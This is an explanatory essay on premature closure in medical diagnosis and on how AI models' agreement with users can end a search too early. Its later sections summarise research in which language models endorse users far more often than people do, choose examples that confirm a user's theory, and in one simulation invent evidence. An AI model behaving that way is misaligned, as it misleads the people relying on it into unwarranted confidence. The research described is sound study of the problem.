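In *Premature closure underlies bias in medical diagnosis in students*, Al Essa, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) tried to observe closure as it happened. A misleading clue might cause errors by leading people to settle on a diagnosis and pay less attention to the rest of the case, or by making them consider several competing diagnoses, which would take longer. The researchers could use reading times to distinguish between these two explanations.

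The researchers gave 12 written cases to 58 fourth-year medical students in the United Arab Emirates. Three screens showed the patient's history, physical examination and laboratory results, and a hidden timer recorded how long the student spent on each screen. Every student saw four cases with no misleading finding, four with one near the beginning and four with one near the end. In one case, a 45-year-old lawyer had pain in his upper abdomen, and the correct diagnosis was cirrhosis of the liver. The misleading version mentioned his surgery for prostate cancer five years earlier, which tempted students to conclude that the cancer had returned. Two experts scored each diagnosis as correct (1), partly correct (0.5) or incorrect (0).

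| Misleading finding | Average accuracy | Diagnoses that fitted the misleading finding | Reading time per word |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.27 | 13% | 0.490 seconds |
| Early | 0.11 | 33% | 0.436 seconds |
| Late | 0.17 | 30% | 0.463 seconds |

Students read significantly faster when the misleading finding came early, but the difference was small, about nine seconds on a 170-word case (74 instead of 83). The effect was clearest on the physical examination screen, where time per word fell from 0.486 to 0.410 seconds. Because students did not slow down, Al Essa and colleagues reject the idea that early clues lead them to weigh competing diagnoses. They believe theirs is the first study to measure premature closure directly.

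The data don't support a conclusion that strong. Every student went through all three screens before giving a diagnosis, so none could stop early. The experiment measured reading speed, and fast reading is a sign of closure only if the reader has stopped considering other diagnoses. Al Essa and colleagues acknowledge that a student who suspects cancer and reads on mainly for signs of it would also speed up. Reading this way would be positive testing, the strategy Wason's students relied on.

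The results for late findings are also evidence against the idea that hurried reading caused the errors. Late findings led to almost as many wrong diagnoses as early ones, with no significant difference in accuracy, yet students given a late finding did not read significantly faster than with the normal version. It is unclear whether the finding's position affected reading speed at all, because the researchers compared each condition with the normal version but reported no test of early against late. The average for late findings was exactly halfway between the averages for early findings and the normal version.

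The instructions may also have contributed. Students were asked to imagine a busy emergency room and work as quickly as possible, and were told that "the first impression is often correct". The instructions alone cannot explain a difference between conditions, because everyone read the same ones, but Al Essa and colleagues accept that they may have amplified it. The cases were also very hard for these students, who averaged only 0.27 even with nothing to mislead them. Reading more slowly might not have helped them much, and if they could not use the material, skimming it was not obviously premature.

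### A diagnosis supplied in advance

Meyer and colleagues let participants choose what to ask, which is closer to how people investigate a problem with an assistant. Participants examined a breathing mannequin with a pulse while a doctor in another room spoke as the patient, a 49-year-old man having a heart attack. The researchers varied only his first answer. He said he had phoned his family doctor about chest pain and shortness of breath, and that the doctor had called it an emergency, a heart attack or a pulmonary embolism (a blood clot in the lungs). After four minutes, a senior doctor interrupted and asked for the likely diagnosis. Participants who had heard the wrong diagnosis got a fifth minute, to make up for the time they might spend testing it.

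| Participants | What the family doctor had said | Number | Correct final diagnosis | Questions asked (median) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | Emergency | 52 | 92% | 7 |
| Students | Heart attack | 52 | 94% | 5 |
| Students | Pulmonary embolism | 52 | 27% | 7 |
| Doctors | Emergency | 21 | 95% | 10 |
| Doctors | Pulmonary embolism | 23 | 65% | 11 |

Nearly everyone solved the case when the family doctor had offered no diagnosis, so it was well within the participants' ability. Among those given a wrong diagnosis, 31 of the 52 students and 6 of the 23 doctors repeated it as their own. The researchers had planned for about 80 doctors but ended the doctors' part of the trial at 44, under a sequential rule related to Wald's. Trials that stop early because an effect looks large tend to overestimate it, so the true harm to doctors may be somewhat smaller.

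According to the paper's discussion, participants asked fewer questions when they had a diagnosis beforehand, whether it was right or wrong. The counts only partly support this. Doctors asked about as many questions with the wrong diagnosis as with none. So did students, although they asked fewer per minute (1.4 against 1.8) because they had more time. Only the students who heard the correct diagnosis asked fewer questions in total, and they were as accurate as those who heard none. There is nothing wrong with asking fewer questions in that case, since a family doctor's opinion is itself evidence.

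The wrong diagnosis changed what people looked for. Twelve of the 23 doctors who heard it ordered a blood test for clots, compared with 3 of 18 in the other group, and far fewer gave nitroglycerin, a heart drug. But they asked few questions to test the suggestion. The typical student asked one question specific to pulmonary embolism, and the typical doctor asked three. The patient would have answered no to questions about a cough, a swollen leg or recent travel. The students who reached the right diagnosis anyway were more likely to have asked what the pain felt like and whether it spread. The patient had a pressing pain that ran to his left elbow and neck.

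These results don't show when participants would have stopped investigating, because the senior doctor ended every examination. A wrong answer at that point also doesn't mean that the participant had closed the question. Six of the eight doctors who gave a wrong final diagnosis had already ordered a full electrocardiogram, a recording of the heart's electrical activity that would probably have exposed the mistake. Only 14 of the 38 students who were wrong had ordered one.

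### Satisfaction of search

Radiologists noticed a related problem in the 1960s. Someone who finds one abnormality in an image becomes more likely to miss another. *Why we still miss breast cancers* describes a 48-year-old woman with a lump in her right breast. Her mammogram showed a tumour there, but a subtler asymmetry in the left breast went unnoticed until a later scan revealed a second cancer.

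The usual name for this, "satisfaction of search", implies that the radiologist finds something, feels satisfied and stops looking. *From "satisfaction of search" to "subsequent search misses"* (Adamo, Gereke and colleagues, 2021) reports that about 30 years passed before anyone tested this explanation, and the first results did not support it. When Berbaum and colleagues added an artificial nodule to chest X-rays, radiologists missed more of the real abnormalities but spent just as long on each image. In a later experiment with a 30-second limit, radiologists did spend less time on images with two abnormalities, but they ran out of time on more than 80% of trials, so it is hard to know when they would have chosen to stop. They had also looked directly at about 90% of the abnormalities they missed, which suggests that they failed to recognise them. Finding one abnormality may prime people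 to look for similar ones, or it may occupy attention and memory that they need to find the next. In laboratory searches, people missed fewer second targets when the first disappeared after they found it.

Total viewing time can hide early stopping. *Satisfaction of search* (Hollingworth, Niu and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier study of chest CT scans, which radiologists read slice by slice. Adding a nodule led the radiologists to spend 9 seconds longer on the slices that contained it and 12 seconds less on the rest, so the total hardly changed.

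In their own experiment, a free-stopping study, Hollingworth and colleagues asked 60 people with no medical training to find "ghosts in the forest", faint faces hidden in photographs of woods and jungles. Each scene had zero, one or two faces, some much easier to see than others. Participants clicked on each face they found, then on a red X when they believed they had found them all. They had 30 minutes for 60 scenes.

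Participants found 58% of the hard-to-spot faces that appeared alone, but only 48% of those that shared a scene with an easy one. When they missed the hard face, they gave up after an average of 16.5 seconds if it was the only one, but after 12.8 seconds if they had found an easy one. People who habitually searched longer after finding one face also found more of the second faces (a correlation of 0.54). Eighteen radiologists who did a shorter version showed the same pattern, finding 69% of the hard faces that appeared alone and 50% of those alongside an easy one.

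So people in this task stop sooner after finding something, but not necessarily too soon. Of the 36 scenes with an easy face, 12 also had a hard one, so a person who had just found an easy face had a one in three chance that another remained. Of the 24 scenes without an easy face, 12 had a hard one, a chance of one in two. Under the threshold rule, people should therefore give up sooner after a find. Participants did not know these proportions, but in the practice scenes, too, a hard face was less likely when there was an easy one. Expectations seem to affect how long people look. Adamo and colleagues cite a study in which people who expected a second target searched longer for it.

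Stopping early could be much harder to justify in a hospital. According to *Why we still miss breast cancers*, between 6% and 60% of breast malignancies may involve more than one tumour site, so finding one tumour is a poor reason to stop looking for others.

### Doctors advised by language models

Most trials that give doctors a language model's diagnosis have measured accuracy. In the 2025 trial *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 doctors in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases with optional advice from ChatGPT. All had completed a 20-hour course on AI, which covered how to evaluate its output critically. For half of them, the researchers planted errors in the advice on three cases. Those doctors put the right diagnosis first 76% of the time, compared with 91% for the doctors offered sound advice. NEJM Clinician reports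 that about 70% of the participants consulted the advice. The results show that wrong advice lowered accuracy, but they don't show whether doctors who read it asked fewer questions afterwards.

The time doctors spend on a case is a rough measure of how much they kept investigating, and the results on it are inconsistent. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave some of their 50 doctors access to a language model. Those doctors averaged 519 seconds per case, compared with 565 for the others. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes the difference as not statistically significant.

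*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) found that doctors took longer when they could see an AI assistant's suggestions. Thirteen family doctors in Spain questioned simulated patients aloud in 260 consultations. The assistant followed every conversation but displayed its suggestions in only 140 of them. Those consultations averaged 364 seconds, compared with 329 for the rest. The display also proposed questions for the doctor to ask, which could account for the extra time.

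Running the assistant in the background also let the researchers measure how often doctors made the same mistake as the AI without seeing its suggestion. When the suggestion was wrong, the doctor's first diagnosis matched it in 29 of 51 consultations (57%) where it was visible and 19 of 47 (40%) where it was hidden. Attributing all 29 matches to the display would therefore overstate its effect. The difference of 17 percentage points could be due to chance (p = 0.09). The researchers did not report consultation times separately for right and wrong suggestions. At least one of them is affiliated with Medsys AI, the company that makes the assistant.

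Everett, Bunning and colleagues, in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026), measured how doctors revised their answers as well as how accurate the answers were. Forty-three doctors diagnosed written cases alone, gave their answers to a customised version of GPT-4, read its analysis and then kept or changed their answers. Their scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 36% of cases and fell in 8%. Fourteen of the 43 asked the model nothing beyond the required input, but all 14 still changed something in their answers. Among 27 other doctors, who read the model's analysis before answering, only three asked nothing further. Asking no follow-up questions is therefore weak evidence that someone has stopped thinking. The model's advice was mostly good and the researchers planted no errors in it, so the trial provides little evidence of how doctors respond when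 the advice is wrong.

*Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* found that doctors who received misleading model output often kept their first answer or gave a worse one, and that reading the model's reasoning did not help. The worse answers are concerning, but the unchanged ones are harder to interpret, because misleading advice contains little that could improve an answer.

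### A bias or missing knowledge

Some researchers treat premature closure as a bias that doctors can learn to resist. Mull and Reilly, in a review for clinicians, list it among common cognitive errors, alongside overconfidence and confirmation bias, and say that organisations can reduce diagnostic errors. Awanzo and Thompson also classify it as a bias, and the remedies they collected include feedback, training and changes in workplace culture.

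Al Essa and colleagues disagree. They argue that closure happens when a doctor becomes confident in a misleading first idea, and that doctors can be misled because they lack knowledge. They cite their own earlier experiments, in which biasing information had no effect on doctors who knew enough about the relevant diseases, particularly the findings that distinguish similar ones.

The error reviews seem to favour the first view, since Graber and colleagues rarely found that a doctor lacked knowledge. But a patient's record shows what the doctor did, and reviewers may struggle to infer from it what she did not know. Results differ in studies of less experienced people. Meyer and colleagues cite a study in which medical students misdiagnosed 43% of written cases, mainly because they lacked skills or knowledge or misjudged the context. Premature closure appeared in only 10%.

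Meyer and colleagues' trial looks at first like strong evidence against the knowledge view. Before the simulation, the students listed the typical symptoms of a heart attack. Those who listed the type of pain and its spread were no more likely than the others to ask the patient about them. Among students who heard the wrong diagnosis, those who recognized that it was wrong had scored no better on the knowledge tests than those who repeated it.

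However, the tests did not cover the kind of knowledge that Al Essa and colleagues mean. Chest pain and breathlessness occur with both a heart attack and a clot in the lungs, so they barely change the odds between the two. To avoid the wrong diagnosis, a student had to know that pressing pain running down the left arm is much more likely with a heart attack than with a clot. A person can know that a symptom is typical of one disease without knowing how much more likely it is in that disease than in another.

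Greater expertise only partly protects people from being misled. In the simulator, the wrong diagnosis misled doctors less often than students, but it still misled some. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a similar pattern in 27 radiologists who read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers and from 82% to 46% among the most experienced. The most experienced radiologists presumably knew how to tell a suspicious mammogram from a harmless one, since they were usually right without a wrong suggestion, so missing knowledge is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

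Lack of knowledge may explain why people feel they have done enough. A student who does not know which question would separate two diseases cannot tell that she has failed to ask it. Diagnostic time-outs, checklists and structured reflection depend partly on the doctor knowing what to reconsider. A little knowledge may even strengthen the feeling of having done enough, as it seemed to for students who crammed for five minutes in Hong and colleagues' experiment.

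### From doctors to people with an assistant

The driver is in a weaker position than these doctors in some respects. She is not a mechanic, and if wrong suggestions mislead students more than doctors, they may well mislead her too. She also has no professional routine to protect her. Most of the doctors who misdiagnosed the accountant had ordered a test that would probably have corrected the diagnosis, but nothing in her situation prompts her to have the charging system tested.

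However, she is in no great hurry. Al Essa and colleagues told their students to rush, Meyer and colleagues allowed four or five minutes, and Hollingworth and colleagues set a limit that averaged 30 seconds per picture. This time pressure may have caused some of the early stopping and careless reading in these studies. The search for hidden faces is the most direct evidence about people without training, but a face is plainly there once someone has found it, whereas a theory about an alternator may feel like a discovery and still be wrong.

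The order of events also differs. In the simulator and most of the AI trials, participants were given a diagnosis before they had settled on one, whereas the driver states her own conclusion first and the assistant then agrees with it. The doctors in Everett and colleagues' trial who wrote their answers first come closest to this, and the order affected the model as well as the doctors. In a sample of 58 cases, the model's list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses 3% of the time when it answered first and 48% when it had already been given them, even though the researchers had instructed it to disregard them. More than 90% of the doctors said the model's recommendations had made them more confident in their own diagnoses, although some of the agreement they saw probably came from the answers they had just typed in.

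## How agreement comes to count as evidence

An assistant's agreement is evidence for a conclusion only if the assistant would have been less likely to agree with a wrong one. In Everett and colleagues' trial, the model had already seen the doctors' diagnoses when it repeated them, so its agreement was weak evidence about their patients. The driver's assistant had also seen her theory before agreeing with it. How much its agreement should raise her confidence depends on how readily assistants endorse wrong ideas compared with right ones.

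### How often assistants affirm people

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) compared how often 11 language models and people endorsed what a user had done or planned to do, using 3,027 requests for advice on personal and social matters. People endorsed the action 39% of the time, and the models averaged about 87%, or 48 percentage points more. Cheng, Lee and colleagues write in the paper's summary, which pools their results, that AI affirmed users "49% more often" than humans, and Scientific American repeated this as "49 percent more likely" in *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships*. Both phrases understate the gap because the figure is in percentage points. The Decoder reported that the models ranged from 38 to 55 points above the human rate, which means even the least affirming model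 endorsed users' actions about twice as often as people did.

These percentages cover only replies that clearly took a side, which the typical model did on 885 of the 3,027 questions. Many of the people asking may also have done nothing wrong, so a high rate of endorsement is not in itself sycophancy. Cheng and colleagues therefore added 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and readers vote on who was at fault, choosing only posts in which readers had decided against the writer. The models sided with the writer in 51% of them. The researchers also assembled 6,560 statements describing potentially harmful acts, such as forging a supervisor's signature, and the models endorsed the act in 47% of the cases where they took a side.

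Some of these models, including GPT-4o, are now old. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) tested 102 others, among them the models behind the leading chat products of September 2026. They sent each model messages about 30 economic decisions, in which the user leaned one way or the other. Every model gave more arguments for the user's leaning than against it, and the imbalance has shown no significant trend since 2024.

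### What affirmation does to conviction

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In two, participants imagined themselves in a dispute where Reddit readers had found them at fault, and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their behaviour. In the third, 800 people recalled a real conflict and discussed it for eight turns with a model set up to endorse or criticise them. Everyone then rated on a seven-point scale how far they had been in the right.

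People who got the endorsement felt more in the right, by 2.04 and 1.53 points in the imagined disputes and 1.04 points in the real ones. They were also less willing to apologise or make amends. Telling people that the reply came from an AI rather than a person made them trust it less but did not weaken the endorsement's effect. A warm style did not change how right people felt.

None of the three experiments included a neutral reply, so it is unclear how much of the gap came from endorsement raising people's conviction and how much from criticism lowering it. Cheng and colleagues had considered including one, but people often took neutral replies as quiet endorsement, as the driver might have done if her assistant had answered "it could well be".

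Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025) included a neutral comparison in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, which reports three experiments on political topics with 3,285 people. *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"* (Hedrih, 2026) describes the first experiment, in which 1,083 Americans rated their view of gun control and their certainty before and after a short chat with GPT-4o. The researchers told the model to validate the views of one group and challenge those of another, and gave it no instructions for a third. A control group chatted about owning dogs and cats.

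In *What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'*, Iyer (2025) reports that a validating chatbot, which had been told to be agreeable, raised people's certainty by 4.04 percentage points and made their views 2.68 points more extreme. The model without instructions did not make views significantly more extreme, which surprised the researchers.

A rise of four points is small, but if certainty behaved like a probability, it would take the driver from 91% to 95%, the point at which she stops investigating. Neither team recorded whether people looked further into the dispute or the political issue, so their results concern only conviction.

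### Why training rewards agreement

Developers train assistants partly on people's preferences. Raters see two answers to the same question and pick the one they prefer. Developers train a second model to predict these choices, then adjust the assistant to produce answers that this model scores highly. If raters even slightly prefer answers that match their opinions, this training will make the assistant agree with people more often, even though nobody asked for that.

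*AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification* (Cheng and Reshidi, 2026) lists this as one of three common explanations of sycophancy. Another is that developers also train models on users' own reactions. OpenAI withdrew one 2025 update and blamed its sycophancy partly on giving too much weight to thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The third is that sycophancy grows as models get larger and as developers train them to follow instructions. Batista and Griffiths suggest that when a user states a hypothesis and asks for help, a model following instructions may treat this as a request for supporting examples.

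Users seem to like agreement. Participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments rated the endorsing replies 9 to 15% higher in quality than the critical ones, and were about 13% more inclined to return to the model. But when Conlon and Schwardmann compared an ordinary chatbot with one they had told to be more sycophantic, people found the more sycophantic one slightly less useful and less enjoyable. These results are compatible because Cheng and colleagues compared endorsement with criticism, while Conlon and Schwardmann compared a lot of agreement with even more. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that companies may already supply about as much validation as users want.

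### What a "yes" is worth

Suppose the driver has made only one real check, with a likelihood ratio of 3, so her odds for the alternator are 3 to 1. She tells the assistant her theory, and it agrees. She explains her reasoning a little more and asks again, and it agrees again. Each "yes" feels like another check, so she multiplies her odds by 3 both times, reaches 27 to 1 and orders the part.

To work out how strongly a "yes" supports her view, she would need to know how often the assistant agrees with people who are right and how often it agrees with people who are wrong. Suppose those rates are 90% and 80%. The likelihood ratio of an agreement is then 0.90/0.80, or 1.125. Two agreements bring her odds to 3 × 1.125 × 1.125, or about 3.8 to 1, which is a probability of 79%.

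| | Odds she believes | Odds the evidence supports | What the garage's test seems worth | What it is worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After one real check | 3 to 1 | 3 to 1 | $100 | $100 |
| After one "yes" | 9 to 1 | 3.4 to 1 | $40 | $91 |
| After two | 27 to 1 | 3.8 to 1 | $14 | $83 |

She passes up a test that costs $20 and is worth $83, which is premature closure. If each independent agreement multiplies her odds by 1.125, she would need 16 of them to get from 3 to 1 to her threshold of 19 to 1.

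A simple model shows where figures like 90% and 80% could come from. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026) treats each reply as a lottery. With probability λ (lambda), the assistant repeats the user's view whatever it has worked out for itself, and otherwise it reports its own judgment. If that judgment is right with probability *a*, the likelihood ratio of an agreement is

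[λ + (1 − λ)*a*] / [λ + (1 − λ)(1 − *a*)].

Suppose an assistant echoes the driver 70% of the time and otherwise gives its own judgment, which is right two times in three. It will agree with her 90% of the time when she is right and 80% of the time when she is wrong. Without the echoing, its agreement would have a likelihood ratio of 2. Making the assistant more knowledgeable helps little. Even if its own judgment were never wrong, the likelihood ratio would be only 1/0.7, or about 1.43, because she couldn't tell agreement based on its own judgment from echoing.

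A "no" keeps its full value as evidence, because echoing a user never produces one. In this example, the assistant disagrees with 10% of people who are right and 20% of those who are wrong, so a "no" halves her odds of being right, just as it would from an assistant that never echoed anyone. Someone whose assistant agrees readily should therefore take its occasional objections seriously.

The figures are invented, but research on real models suggests that treating a "yes" as a factor of 3 is too generous. Batista and Griffiths cite a 2025 study by Wang and colleagues in which users stated a wrong answer as their belief. Models from seven families agreed with them 63.7% of the time on average, with a range of 46.6% to 95.1%. If a model agrees with 63.7% of people who are wrong, its agreement has a likelihood ratio of at most 1/0.637, or about 1.6, even if it agrees with everyone who is right.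 Two independent agreements at that maximum would bring the driver's odds to about 7 to 1. In the Reddit disputes, where the models sided with 51% of people in the wrong, the maximum ratio is about 2 by the same reasoning.

The driver's two agreements probably aren't independent either, since the same assistant gave both after reading the same account. If the second "yes" was certain to follow the first, it adds no evidence and her odds stay at 3.4 to 1. A long conversation may even make later agreements weaker evidence, since *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) reports that models often become more sycophantic when they have context from earlier interaction.

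The example shows that a modest overestimate, repeated twice, is enough to end a search that should have continued. But nobody has shown that people multiply by 3, or by any other number, when an assistant agrees with them, and the rating scales in the experiments on conviction do not convert into likelihood ratios.

### When the assistant chooses the examples

An assistant can also agree with a user through the information it selects. Once the driver has mentioned the alternator, the assistant may offer stories of other people's failed alternators. Batista and Griffiths worked out how this selection affects a user who reasons perfectly but assumes that the assistant picks its examples impartially.

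The user begins with some data, *d*₀, which leave her with a degree of belief in each hypothesis, written *p*(*h* | *d*₀). She names one hypothesis, *h*\*, and is more likely to name a hypothesis the more she believes it. An impartial assistant would ignore *h*\* and draw its next example, *d*₁, from the world as it is. A sycophantic one draws from *p*(*d* | *h*\*), which means it supplies the kind of example she would expect to see if *h*\* were true. In both cases she updates by Bayes' rule, multiplying her belief in each hypothesis by the probability of the example under it and rescaling so that the total is 1:

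*p*(*h* | *d*₀, *d*₁) ∝ *p*(*d*₁ | *h*) × *p*(*h* | *d*₀).

With impartial examples, her belief settles on the truth as they accumulate, provided that the truth is among the hypotheses she considers. With sycophantic examples, Batista and Griffiths averaged over every hypothesis she might name and every example she might then receive, and found that

average of *p*(*h* | *d*₀, *d*₁) = *p*(*h* | *d*₀).

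On average, the user's beliefs do not change. She names each hypothesis in proportion to her belief in it, and the assistant draws an example from the one she names. Each kind of example therefore appears exactly as often as she expected, so the shifts in her beliefs cancel out on average.

Suppose a large group of drivers have cars with the same fault. Each driver puts the chance that it is the alternator at 75%, so three-quarters of them name the alternator and the rest name a faulty circuit. The assistant tells each driver one repair story, which supports the cause the driver named three times in four. As a result, 62.5% of the drivers hear an alternator story and raise their estimate for the alternator to 90%, while 37.5% hear a circuit story and lower it to 50%. The average estimate stays at 75%, whichever fault the cars have. If the circuit were at fault and the assistant chose stories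 impartially, only a quarter of the drivers would hear an alternator story, and the average would fall to 60%, closer to the truth.

An individual driver who keeps naming the alternator, however, will hear about three alternator stories for every circuit story. After four stories, her odds on the alternator, which started at 3 to 1, have risen to 27 to 1, the same odds she reached by counting two agreements as checks. But she would have heard the same stories if the circuit had been at fault, so the evidence still supports odds of 3 to 1.

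Her only mistake in the derivation is a false belief about how the assistant picks its examples, so the result doesn't depend on wishful thinking. The derivation assumes that people name hypotheses in proportion to their belief, but many people would name the likeliest one. If all the drivers said "alternator", their average belief in it would rise to 80% whichever fault they had. A real group's average belief could therefore move away from the truth instead of staying the same.

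### Three rounds with a hidden rule

Batista and Griffiths tested their prediction on 557 people, using a version of Wason's number puzzle in which the hidden rule was that all three numbers were even. Everyone began with 2-4-6, proposed a rule and rated from 0 to 100 how likely it was to be correct. An AI running GPT-5.1 then showed them another set, and they proposed and rated again, for three rounds in all. Wason's students had devised their own tests, but here the AI supplied every set. The researchers gave it one of five kinds of instruction:

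| What the AI was to do | Found the rule | Average change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Show random sets of even numbers, whatever the person proposed | 29.5% | −56.8 points |
| Show even sets that broke the person's proposed rule | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| Make the person feel intelligent and correct, with no instruction about sets | 11.8% | not stated |
| Show even sets that fitted the person's proposed rule | 8.4% | +9.5 |
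| Run the task, with no other instruction (the default) | 5.9% | +5.4 |

People who saw random sets found the rule five times as often as those who used the default AI. Most of them still failed, but their confidence had fallen by more than half the scale, so many presumably knew they had failed. With the AI instructed to confirm, more than nine in ten people failed, and those who failed had grown 10.5 points more confident on average. The default AI had much the same effect.

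Curiously, random sets worked better than sets chosen to contradict people. Someone who proposes "even numbers that go up by two" might see 2-8-14, which refutes that rule but fits "even numbers that go up in equal steps". A random set can break several such rules at once. This resembles Klayman and Ha's point that the best test depends on how the hypothesis relates to the truth, and it suggests that an assistant that only contradicts its user may not help much.

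The gap between random sets and the default AI is far too large to be due to chance, but some of the other differences are less certain. The disconfirming AI beat the default only narrowly (p = .043 on a one-sided test), and it did not reliably beat the confirming one, although Batista and Griffiths had predicted that it would. Because no group worked without an AI, the experiment can't show that the default AI made people worse at the puzzle than they would have been alone. It shows only that the default AI was much less useful than random examples.

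Dropout rates also differed between groups. In the random group, 16.1% of people never gave a final confidence rating, compared with 1.8% in the confirming group. If people left because they were lost, the random group's success rate is too high. But even if all of those 16% left before proposing a final rule and would have failed, about 25% of the whole group would have succeeded, still four times the default rate. The dropouts could have a larger effect on the confidence figures, since nobody knows how confident the missing people were.

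The experiment had a fixed length, so it could not measure when people would have stopped. The dropouts are not a substitute measure, because a person who abandons a puzzle in frustration has not accepted an answer. For the same reason, they don't show that agreement keeps people going, even though they would suggest this if taken at face value.

The AI that praised people did no worse than the default. With groups of about 100, the rates of 11.8% and 5.9% amount to roughly 12 people and 6, too small a difference to show that praise helped. The choice of examples appears to have mattered more. In their third experiment, Rathje and colleagues tested the two separately by having some chatbots supply facts and others only validate or disagree. One-sided facts accounted for the increase in certainty, while validation mainly made the chat more enjoyable. Conlon and Schwardmann likewise found that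 the share of supporting arguments was the best predictor of people's decisions and flattery was the worst.

This evidence is somewhat reassuring about the driver, whose assistant gave her a "yes" and a compliment but no new facts. The "yes" could still be harmful, however. Conlon and Schwardmann found that how much the chatbot agreed still predicted people's decisions, though less strongly, after controlling for its arguments. They suggest that people may take an adviser's agreement as a sign that they don't need to think again.

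### Users who discount agreement

If the driver knew that her assistant agreed with 80% of people who were wrong, she could count each "yes" as 1.125 and take her car to the garage. Whether agreement misleads people depends on what they believe about the assistant. In Conlon and Schwardmann's model, users know how slanted an assistant's advice is and correct for the slant, which leaves them with whatever information the advice contains. An assistant misleads people there only if it is more sycophantic than they expect.

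Their experiment gives this idea some support. About 1,500 Americans each made ten decisions, such as how much of $3 to send to a stranger or how much tax an imaginary person owed. They first said which way they were leaning, then decided either without help, after talking to an ordinary chatbot, or after talking to one that the researchers had told to help them feel confident in their leaning. The ordinary chatbot was clearly slanted, with 62% of its arguments supporting the participant's side. If people had taken those arguments at face value, those leaning in opposite directions should have ended up further apart.

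After the chat, people who leaned opposite ways were 0.22 standard deviations closer together than those who had no chat. Conlon and Schwardmann had asked 249 researchers to predict the result, and 82% expected the opposite. The chat also made people slightly more accurate on tasks with a correct answer. With the more sycophantic chatbot, 77% of the arguments supported the participant's side, and the benefit disappeared. People who leaned opposite ways were about as far apart as with no chat.

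This is the best evidence that ordinary assistants can help people despite the assistants' slant, and it seriously challenges the view that agreement usually entrenches people's opinions. It is also consistent with Rathje and colleagues, who did not find that an uninstructed model made political views more extreme. But it does not show that people were discounting the slant. The 38% of arguments that went against participants' leanings may simply have told them something new. Conlon and Schwardmann point out that frequent AI users converged more than infrequent users, as they would if experience had taught them to expect flattery, but frequent users may differ in other ways.

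The experiment also does not rule out early stopping. After the ordinary chat, people were more confident that they had made the best decision. On the factual tasks this confidence was partly justified, because they were also more accurate. But each chat lasted between two and a half and four minutes, and the decision followed immediately, so the experiment could not test whether that confidence would have led people to skip a further check.

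Discounting is harder when a person doesn't know how slanted the assistant is. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) simulates that situation. In each of 100 rounds, a user who is unsure about a claim voices an opinion, and a chatbot answers with evidence whose likelihood ratio is 1.5. The chatbot reports a random fact in some rounds and whatever best supports the user's opinion in the rest, inventing evidence if necessary. The researchers varied the share of sycophantic rounds and counted how often the user became 99% sure of something false.

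A naive user, who takes every reply as impartial, was misled in half of all simulations when the chatbot was always sycophantic. An informed user, who knows that the chatbot may be sycophantic and estimates how much from its replies, was misled far less often. When 10 to 50% of the rounds were sycophantic, she was still misled more often than by an impartial chatbot. Above 50%, the flattery became obvious and she stopped trusting the chatbot.

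Chandra and colleagues also tried a chatbot that could choose which facts to report but could only report true ones. This restriction partly protected the naive user, but the informed user did worse than with the chatbot that made things up, probably because selective reporting is harder to detect than invention. An assistant that offered the driver only genuine stories of failed alternators would be hard to catch for the same reason.

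The informed user faces a small but real danger. Someone who starts at even odds and weighs every reply correctly will reach 99 to 1 in favour of a falsehood at most one time in 99, however long she continues. The informed user weighs replies correctly on average across the levels of sycophancy she considers possible, so her risk can exceed that limit at some levels only if it is below the limit at others. Chandra and colleagues reply that even a slight increase in risk is dangerous when a billion people use chatbots. For one person deciding about one car, though, discounting the assistant's agreement would solve most of the problem.

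Real people may not discount agreement nearly so well. Participants in Rathje and colleagues' experiments saw the validating chatbots as unbiased and the disagreeable ones as highly biased, nearly the reverse of what discounting requires. Some of Cheng and colleagues' participants described the endorsing model as "objective", "fair" or "honest". Even recognising insincere agreement may not be enough to make people discount it. Du, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment Without Understanding*, cite studies in which a computer's flattery made people feel good and rate the computer more highly even when they recognised that the flattery was insincere. Those studies measured liking rather than belief, so they do not settle whether people still count agreement as evidence when they know it is insincere.

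### Checking only the surprises

People can also protect themselves by checking answers elsewhere, but how they choose which answers to check may itself make assistants more likely to agree with them. Cheng and Reshidi built a mathematical model of a company that wants its assistant to look as reliable on a user's question as on the benchmarks in its advertising. The user already has an opinion, and the assistant's own assessment differs from it by *t*. The company decides in advance how large a difference, *r*(*t*), the assistant will report. The answer is sycophantic if it is closer to the user's opinion than the assessment is, so that |*r*(*t*)| < |*t*|, and exaggerated if it is further away.

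A well-informed assistant relies less on what the user already thinks, so its answers tend to be bolder. A company with a less reliable assistant can imitate that boldness by exaggerating. Cheng and Reshidi prove that exaggeration remains the best policy if users check all answers equally often, even if they check every one. If users check surprising answers sufficiently more often than expected ones, the best policy is to move some answers closer to the user's opinion. Those answers are more likely to escape a check, which would tend to expose the assistant as less reliable. In this model, the company benefits from agreement only because users check those answers less.

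The proof concerns what would be profitable and is not evidence that any company sets out to do this. The checking habit it assumes is natural and can be reasonable. If the driver's odds are 3 to 1 and her assistant says "no", they fall to 1.5 to 1 and the garage's test is worth $160. If it says "yes", the test is worth $91. She is right to value the test more after the surprising "no", but the test costs only $20, so she should pay for it in both cases.

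## Warmth and the sense of being understood

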